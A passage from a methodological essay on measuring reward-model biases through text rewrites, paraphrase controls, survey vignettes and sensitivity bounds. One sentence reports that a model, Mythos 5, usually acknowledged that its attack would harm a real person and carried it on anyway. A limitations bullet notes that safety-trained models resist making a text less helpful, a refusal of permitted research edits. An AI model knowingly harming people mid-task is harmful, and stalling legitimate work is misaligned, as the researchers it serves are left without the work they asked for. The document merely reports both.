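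Even a one-way change can bias the estimate if the first rewrite doesn't complete it. Suppose each rewrite fixes half of the remaining typos. Better spelling then adds 0.15 points to the polite rewrite's score and 0.225 to the second rewrite's, both relative to the original, so the double rewrite estimates the effect of politeness as 0.025 instead of 0.1. Starting from polite replies would give 0.175, so the errors would cancel on average in a dataset with equal numbers of polite and impolite replies. A third rewrite could reveal the problem, because making the reply polite again would give a higher score than the first polite version had.

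### Tests where the answer was known

In the experiment with typos and opening vowels, single rewrites gave wrong estimates of the vowel's effect, but double rewrites kept the estimate close to zero. One review began "Imagine that you aer asked by yoru date". GPT-4o changed this to "Picture being asked by your date" and then back to "Imagine being asked by your date". The three versions scored 0.064, 0.096 and 0.095. The opening vowel lowers the score by an estimated 0.032 points if we compare the original with the first rewrite, but by only 0.001 if we compare the two rewrites.

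GPT-4o sometimes corrected very little. In another review it fixed the typos in the first sentence and left "adn", "teh" and many others in the rest. This did no harm, because the second rewrite left them too, and typos in both rewrites cancel.

Another experiment used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model, with 11 samples of about 9,000 film reviews each. The classifier is accurate, so a review's length should barely affect its score. In the first sample, half of the favourable reviews and half of the unfavourable ones were long. The share of long reviews then rose among the favourable ones and fell among the unfavourable ones from sample to sample, until every favourable review was long and every unfavourable one was short. The effect of length estimated by the dataset comparison grew with each sample, because the long reviews were increasingly the favourable ones, while the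 double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero throughout.

This is strong evidence against dataset comparisons, but weaker evidence on whether a second rewrite is necessary, because a single rewrite also compares versions of the same review.

The third experiment estimated the effect of helpfulness on the scores of ArmoRM, an open reward model. It used 5,148 answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people have rated each answer's helpfulness and complexity. The researchers again varied how often the two went together. The estimate from comparing answers in the dataset rose as the correlation grew. The estimate from single rewrites stayed nearly constant, and the estimate from double rewrites varied even less.

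The true effect of helpfulness in this experiment was unknown, so the test was whether the estimate stayed the same, which can happen even if the estimate is biased. If GPT-4o made answers more complex by the same amount each time it made them more helpful, an additive reward model would give the same wrong estimate in every sample. None of the three experiments deliberately introduced a direction-dependent change. The typo corrections went one way, and the method can remove that kind of change.

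### Length bias in real reward models

Reber and colleagues then tried both the dataset comparison and the double rewrite on three open reward models. For FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, the estimated effect of length was much larger with the dataset comparison than with the double rewrite, and they conclude that earlier reports may have exaggerated the model's length bias. The company NCSOFT had built another of the models to correct several biases in FsfairX, including length bias. The double rewrite showed that NCSOFT had removed whatever length bias there was but had also made the model penalize complexity. The third model, ArmoRM, had little length bias and did not penalize complexity.

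But the two methods may measure different things. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that part of the correlation between length and reward reflects real content, because scores rise with length when the extra words carry information. Longer answers in a dataset often contain more information, but GPT-4o's longer versions may not, because it is told to change nothing else. In one sample, it expanded an explanation of why people shake their limbs after stretching from 71 words to 117 and added almost no content. The dataset comparison therefore overstates the response to padding, but a reward model that gives higher scores to fuller answers may be working as intended.

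The same work reports that the relation between length and reward flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens, so an estimate of length bias depends on how long the original answers are. A reward model that scores 80-word answers much higher than 40-word ones might appear to have no length bias in a test on long answers.

For the reward model ArmoRM and a set of answers that people wrote to questions from the public, single and double rewrites gave very different estimates of the effect of length. Other attributes and datasets showed similar gaps. Because the true effects are unknown, these gaps show only that the second rewrite changes the estimate. The stretching example shows how hard it can be to tell which estimate is better. The original answer scored 0.113, the longer version 0.127, and the version that GPT-4o shortened again 0.138, so the single rewrite implies that length raises the score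 and the double rewrite implies that length lowers it.

The double rewrite may be right, because both rewrites repair the original's clumsy phrase about nerves that resist a stretch "by opposing muscles to contract". But the final version has 56 words, 15 fewer than the original, and is noticeably crisper. If GPT-4o tightens its prose whenever it shortens a text, the double rewrite has replaced one off-target change with another.

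Complexity has a similar problem. In a sample answer about separation anxiety, the complex version has 88 words and the simple one 77, so they also differ in length. This probably doesn't explain why NCSOFT's model penalizes complexity, since that model seemed not to respond to length. But the complex versions also contain stock phrases such as "aligns seamlessly", and a reward model might penalize those phrases but not complex ideas.

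### Edits that the rewriter cannot undo

The proof also assumes that each rewrite sets the target to the value the researcher requested. One HelpSteer prompt asks for hit songs from the early 2000s, and the original answer lists five with their chart positions. When asked to make this answer less helpful, GPT-4o wrote only "Here are some songs from the 2000s." When asked to make that version helpful again, it added "Of course!" and said the reader might enjoy exploring the songs, but still named none.

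The original scored 0.102, the first rewrite 0.059 and the second rewrite 0.068. The estimated effect of helpfulness is 0.043 if we compare the original with the first rewrite, and 0.009 if we compare the two rewrites. Here the first estimate is closer to what most people would mean by the effect of helpfulness, because the second rewrite restored a friendly tone but not the help.

Starting from an unhelpful answer avoids this problem but can cause the opposite one. An answer about vaccine vial monitors, labelled unhelpful, scored 0.077. GPT-4o rewrote it to be more helpful, and that version scored 0.080. When GPT-4o then made the answer unhelpful again, it cut the text to little more than a statement that the monitors have been around since 1996, which scored 0.045. The single rewrite gives an effect of 0.003 and the double rewrite 0.035.

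The researchers published eight randomly chosen answers from this experiment. Across these eight, the average effect of helpfulness is 0.033 with the single rewrite and 0.004 with the double rewrite. Eight answers are too few to estimate either figure well, but the gap is large enough that anyone using the method for helpfulness should check whether the second rewrite is as helpful as the original.

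One cause is that GPT-4o saw the response without the prompt, so it may not have known that anyone had asked for songs. Reber and colleagues give this as an important limitation, and they mention several others:

- The method treats attributes as present or absent. A researcher can split length into "long" and "short" at some threshold, but the result then says little about how the score changes with each extra word.
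- Some texts have no clear value of the attribute. A neutral question about folding clothes so that they are "always the same size" came back from two changes of sentiment as one about clothes that are "annoyingly the same size".
- The wording of the instruction partly determines what "helpful" means, so somebody has to read the rewrites and revise the prompt. When the text was itself a question, the rewriter often answered it.
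- Language models with safety training are reluctant to make a text less helpful.

### Later uses and alternatives

The method also works with AI judges that compare two answers instead of scoring each one. The judge is given the two rewrites to compare, as in the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues. But for their corrective training, they rewrote only the rejected answer in each pair, so a reward model could also learn to penalize the unintended changes that a second rewrite would have cancelled.

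This problem is common to methods that train on rewrites. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) also trains reward models on answers that a language model has rewritten to change one attribute, such as factual accuracy. The paper calls these answers imperfect approximations because producing an ideal counterfactual text is intractable.

*RewardExplainer* tries to reduce off-target changes instead of cancelling them. Before each edit, it checks whether the behaviour applies to the answer and locates the passage that shows it, so the rewriter can work on that passage. The researchers compared its edits with random edits and with edits from a plain instruction on 50 pairs of answers. Two language models graded every edit from 1 to 10 for how well it changed the target and preserved the rest. One of the graders, GPT-5-mini, had also written the edits, and a model may overlook its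 own habits. Local edits should reduce both one-way and direction-dependent changes, while a second rewrite cannot reduce both. But they work better for adding a missing citation than for changing a quality like politeness that runs through the whole text.

*VoirDire* still compares originals with single rewrites, but one-way changes such as typo corrections probably matter less for its purpose. It measures how the scores of a panel of AI judges respond to changes in surface features, then combines the scores so that those responses count for less. Spelling is one more surface feature to discount, unless the judges are supposed to assess it.

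Another option is to compare the edited text with a paraphrase of the original. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, the answer changed in 14.1%. Someone who ran only the gender swap would have concluded that the model was sensitive to gender, when it may have been about equally sensitive to any change in wording.

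For a fair comparison, the paraphrase should change about as much text as the edit does. In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues gave a language model up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase whose share of changed tokens was within half a percentage point of the edit's. If every attempt missed, they used the closest one that changed less than the edit, so that a paraphrase that changed too much could not hide a real effect. With this control, they found a significant effect of gender or writing style in only five of 120 tests on an earlier medical dataset.

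In an edit test on scores, a paraphrase can replace the second rewrite. If the paraphraser fixes the typos and keeps the reply curt, the paraphrase scores 6.3, and subtracting this from the polite rewrite's 6.4 gives 0.1. Paraphrasing also avoids the missing-songs problem, because nobody has to restore what an earlier rewrite deleted. But it fails on direction-dependent changes for the same reason. A paraphrase of a curt 80-word reply will still have about 80 words, so the polite version's 25 extra words still affect the estimate. Matching the share of changed tokens doesn't help, since a paraphraser can replace 25 words without lengthening the reply.

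Equal flip rates also do not prove that gender has no effect, because they do not measure the direction of the changes. Yang and colleagues therefore also used a regression that accounts for direction. The regression detected a small but clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

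## What can be concluded when some changes were never measured?

Regression can correct for off-target changes that someone has measured, and a second rewrite cancels those that the rewriter makes in both directions. Neither method corrects for an unmeasured change that depends on the direction of the rewrite. For example, the rewriter might lengthen sentences when it makes a reply polite and shorten them when it makes one curt. If the scoring model gives longer sentences higher scores and nobody has measured sentence length, then length acts like the direct arrow in Scheines's fatal diagram, because the researcher cannot condition on it.

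A longer list of features will catch some of these changes, but no list can be complete. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000 counts of single words and 2.5 billion counts of ordered word pairs, and tone and argument would add more features. A complete list would also be useless, because it would include the words that make a reply polite. Every usable list therefore omits some features, and the researcher has to ask how much they could matter.

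### Eronen's argument about psychology

Psychologists have a harder version of this problem. In *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, Eronen and Bringmann (2021) argue, as Eronen (2020) did at length, that interventions on psychological states are typically fat-handed. An experimenter can change a feeling only through instructions, tasks or other stimuli, which are too imprecise to change one state alone. Anything that makes people feel a loss of control will probably also change their motivation, attention or anxiety. The experimenter has to measure those states through self-reports or behaviour, so it is hard to check what else the intervention changed, or by how much.

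Eronen and Bringmann's main example is ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource. In a typical experiment, people who have just resisted a plate of cookies do worse on a difficult puzzle. But resisting cookies may also make people frustrated or less motivated, and either could explain the poor performance. Hundreds of studies seemed to support the theory before a replication across many laboratories found an average effect of only 0.04 standard deviations. Eronen and Bringmann point out that even if the effect is real, a theory based on motivation and attention could explain it too.

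Eronen (2018) makes an earlier version of the argument in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, and adds that these interventions are probably also "soft", meaning they push the target in one direction while its other causes continue to act. Eronen concludes that researchers have no conceptual tools for drawing causal conclusions from interventions that are both fat-handed and soft. This seems too pessimistic for edit tests, where a researcher can at least bound the error.

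When researchers edit a model's input, the edited text is the whole intervention, and anyone can compare it with the original character by character. If someone later suggests that sentence length might matter, the researchers can measure it in the saved pairs, whereas a psychologist cannot go back and measure how frustrated the participants were. Even so, the researchers do not know which description of the change is relevant to the model.

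### Facts that readers fill in

Even a complete record of the text leaves out what a reader infers from it. Political scientists face this problem in survey experiments, where people read a short invented scenario, called a vignette, and the researcher varies one fact. Readers use that fact to guess others, as Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) explain in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. Two versions of a vignette are *information equivalent* if they leave readers with the same beliefs about the relevant background. Dafoe and colleagues reviewed scenario-based survey experiments and found that researchers showed any awareness of the problem in only 14% of them.

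In 2015, researchers gave 3,080 Americans a vignette about a country that would have a nuclear bomb within six months. Some read that the country was a democracy, and others read that it was not. All were asked whether they would support using force against it. To test for information equivalence, the researchers also asked what readers believed about ten background features, such as the country's region, wealth, main religion and trade with the United States. They asked about these features as of ten years earlier, so that readers would be less likely to treat them as results of democracy.

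The basic vignette mentioned none of these ten features, but the two groups gave significantly different answers about all of them. People who read about a democracy were more likely to imagine a rich, mostly white and Christian country allied with the United States. Any of those beliefs could make someone less willing to attack it.

Dafoe and colleagues tried three remedies:

- *Asking readers to think abstractly.* Telling them that the scenario was not about a specific country made little difference.
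- *Stating the background facts.* Some vignettes specified the country's military strength, trade and alliances. This reduced the differences in beliefs about trade, alliances and closely related features, but almost never removed them. Large differences remained for region, wealth, religion, race and oil.
- *Giving the fact an accidental cause.* In this version, which they call an embedded natural experiment, the country had been a fragile democracy until an officer shot its president. Either the president died and the army took power, or the president survived and so did the democracy. Since luck decided the outcome, readers had less reason to infer anything else from it.

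The third remedy worked best. For most features, it left much smaller differences than the other two did, even for facts stated explicitly under the second remedy.

Under every design, people were less willing to attack a democracy. The estimated effect was slightly larger in the assassination version, so the background beliefs probably did not create the effect. But that version may measure something different, since readers might sympathise with a president who has just survived a shooting. The researchers tested this by reversing the story, so that a dictator's assassination led to democracy, and got a similar estimate. In another experiment, described on the blog Political Violence at a Glance, short vignettes had stronger effects than mock news stories, and the researchers attributed the difference to this kind of confounding.

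Stating more facts can create new problems. Some combinations of facts are implausible, and equalizing one belief across versions of a vignette can make another differ more. If the vignette were set in the Middle East, for example, readers would infer even more about religion from the type of government, because the two are more closely related there than in the world as a whole. Dafoe and colleagues also tested a name swap, in which respondents considered a welfare applicant called Emily or Latoya. Describing the applicant's quality as a worker made most beliefs about the two similar, but beliefs about how likely she was to have grown up poor still differed by name.

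Language models fill in missing facts too. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, had models play shoppers and compared the results with a real experiment on 40 products. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), giving a product's price as $8 instead of $5 also changed the competitors' prices and past prices that the model inferred. Stating those prices in the prompt prevented this but made them unnaturally prominent in the simulated decision. Describing the experiment's design to the model worked better and improved the results of every model Gui and Toubia tested.

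A researcher can look for such inferences by asking a separate copy of the model the background questions, so that the questions don't influence the output under test. But the answers may not show what drives that output. Mythos 5, for example, usually answered that its attack would harm a real person, and continued it anyway.

### Lin and colleagues' estimator

Lin and colleagues assume that the list of features is incomplete. They split each text into *focal* language, the feature under study, and *non-focal* language, everything else. Since nobody can write down all the non-focal language, they replace it with a shorter description, such as the categories of words it contains or the numbers a language model uses to represent it. They then work out how much error the description's omissions could cause.

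For politeness, their estimator would work like this:

1. Train an outcome model to predict a reply's score from its politeness and the description of the rest.
2. Use it to predict every reply's score twice, once as if the reply were polite and once as if it were curt, and average the differences.
3. Train a classifier to estimate, from the description alone, the chance p that a reply is polite.
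4. Multiply each of the outcome model's errors (the actual score minus the predicted one) by 1/p for a polite reply or by −1/(1 − p) for a curt one. Add the average of these products to the result of step 2.

Suppose the outcome model predicts that politeness adds 0.3 points. After weighting, polite replies score 0.15 points less than the model predicts and curt ones score 0.05 more. The estimate is then 0.3 − 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.1.

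Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust, because it is unbiased if either the outcome model or the weights are correct. It does not protect against an omitted feature that affects the score and differs between polite and curt replies, because the omission makes both of them wrong. Lin and colleagues adapt a general result on omitted variables to limit the resulting bias:

size of bias ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

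The first two quantities come from the data. σ is the typical size of the outcome model's errors, and ν is the typical size of the weights (both are root mean squares). The researcher has to supply the other two, which describe the omitted features. C_Y² is the share of the outcome model's squared error that including them would remove. C_D² is the proportion by which including them would increase the average squared weight, and it is larger if they predict politeness better. If the omitted features don't affect the score or don't help predict politeness, C_Y or C_D respectively is zero and there is no bias.

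Dividing the size of the estimate by σν gives the *robustness value*, which is how large C_Y × C_D would have to be to reduce the estimate to zero. Suppose σ is 1 point, half the replies are polite, and the description doesn't help predict which. Every weight is then 2 or −2, so ν is 2, and an estimate of 0.6 has a robustness value of 0.3. An omitted feature could explain this whole estimate if it added 1.25 points and appeared in 74% of polite replies and 26% of curt ones, since 1.25 × (0.74 − 0.26) = 0.6. For an estimate of 0.2, a feature that added 0.66 points and appeared in 65% of polite replies and 35% of curt ones would be enough.

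### Fidelity and overlap in practice

In this limit, the trade-off that Lin and colleagues describe is between σ and ν. A fuller description of the text usually lowers σ (better fidelity) but raises ν (worse overlap), so adding a feature can make an estimate more or less robust.

In tests on Amazon reviews with constructed outcomes, adding word categories made the estimates more robust when the outcome was a simple weighted sum. A nonlinear version was used to estimate the effect of "netspeak", the informal language of online chat. The estimate's robustness value stayed about the same up to six categories and then fell sharply, while the estimate began to move away from the true effect.

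For several features in the simpler version, the estimates got no closer to the truth as the number of categories rose from two to about five, and improved only after that. A researcher who stopped at five because the extra categories seemed to make no difference would have left the bias in place. So an estimate that stays the same as the list grows is weak evidence that the list is long enough.

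The researchers also used their method on the Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs to estimate which drug made people more likely to lose over 5% of their body weight. Two descriptions of the posts had the highest robustness values. One consisted of seven health-related facts that a language model extracted from each post, and the other scored each post on general word categories. The word-category description gave an estimate very close to the clinical trial's result, although it was not designed for this task.

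Sood (2025), in *One Concept at a Time*, proposes taking the description from a language model's internal activity. The researcher collects pairs of texts that differ mainly in politeness and finds the main directions in which the model's activity differs between them. Activity along those directions counts as politeness, and the rest serves as the control. This covers many features that nobody has named, but it assumes that incidental changes average out across the pairs. If every polite text is 25 words longer, the "politeness" directions will include length. Sood therefore recommends checking whether the directions also track length or sentiment, and abandoning the analysis if no clean direction exists.

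### Reporting a limit

The simplest way to report the uncertainty is to choose a limit, in points, on the total contribution of the unmeasured features, then add it to and subtract it from the estimate. Suppose a researcher testing two scoring models has adjusted for length and every other measured feature, and believes the unmeasured features could together contribute at most 0.3 points either way. The last two columns also include sampling error, for score differences with a standard deviation of 1 point.

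| | Estimate | With the limit | With 100 pairs | With 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 1.1 | 0.28 to 0.92 |
| Model B | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.5 | −0.3 to 0.7 | −0.12 to 0.52 |

Model A gives higher scores for politeness even in the worst case. Model B might penalize politeness, and more pairs would not show whether it does. These results also don't establish that A responds to politeness more than B does, since the true effects could be 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B.

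These ranges are only as reliable as the limit of 0.3. One way to justify a limit is to leave out a measured feature and see how much difference it makes. Lin and colleagues did this with the weight-loss posts by removing the categories for movement, science, exercise and healing, one at a time. None of these omissions came close to bringing the lower bound on the estimate down to zero. Hiding the drug names, body weights and words such as "gain" and "loss" had a much larger effect, but the lower bound stayed positive. These bounds account only for bias from omitted features, and sampling error still left the sign of the effect uncertain.

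In the customer-service example, leaving out length raises the estimate from 0.1 to 0.6. A limit of 0.3 therefore assumes that all the unlisted features together matter less than length. This is plausible if length was the largest difference found in a thorough search, but not if the researcher measured length because it is easy to count.

Control edits can provide more direct evidence. The researcher could paraphrase the replies in many ways without changing how polite they are, for example by using synonyms, splitting sentences or reordering points. If no kind of paraphrase shifts the average score by more than 0.3 points, that is some support for the limit. This test includes the effects of features nobody has thought of, because the model still responds to them. But like any paraphrase control, it misses changes that depend on the direction of the edit, and several smaller shifts could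 add up to more than 0.3.

Dafoe and colleagues recommend considering the direction of the bias as well as its size. Suppose the researcher has good evidence that the unmeasured changes can only lower Model B's scores, perhaps because the rewriter adds stock phrases that the model penalizes. The range for Model B's response to politeness is then 0.2 to 0.5 before accounting for sampling error, so the response is positive.

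If the researcher can't justify a limit on the unmeasured contribution, they can instead report how large that contribution would have to be to change the conclusion. For Model A, it would have to be at least 0.6 points, which is more than the effect of the 25 extra words in the original example. For Model B, 0.2 points would be enough, which is the effect of only ten words.
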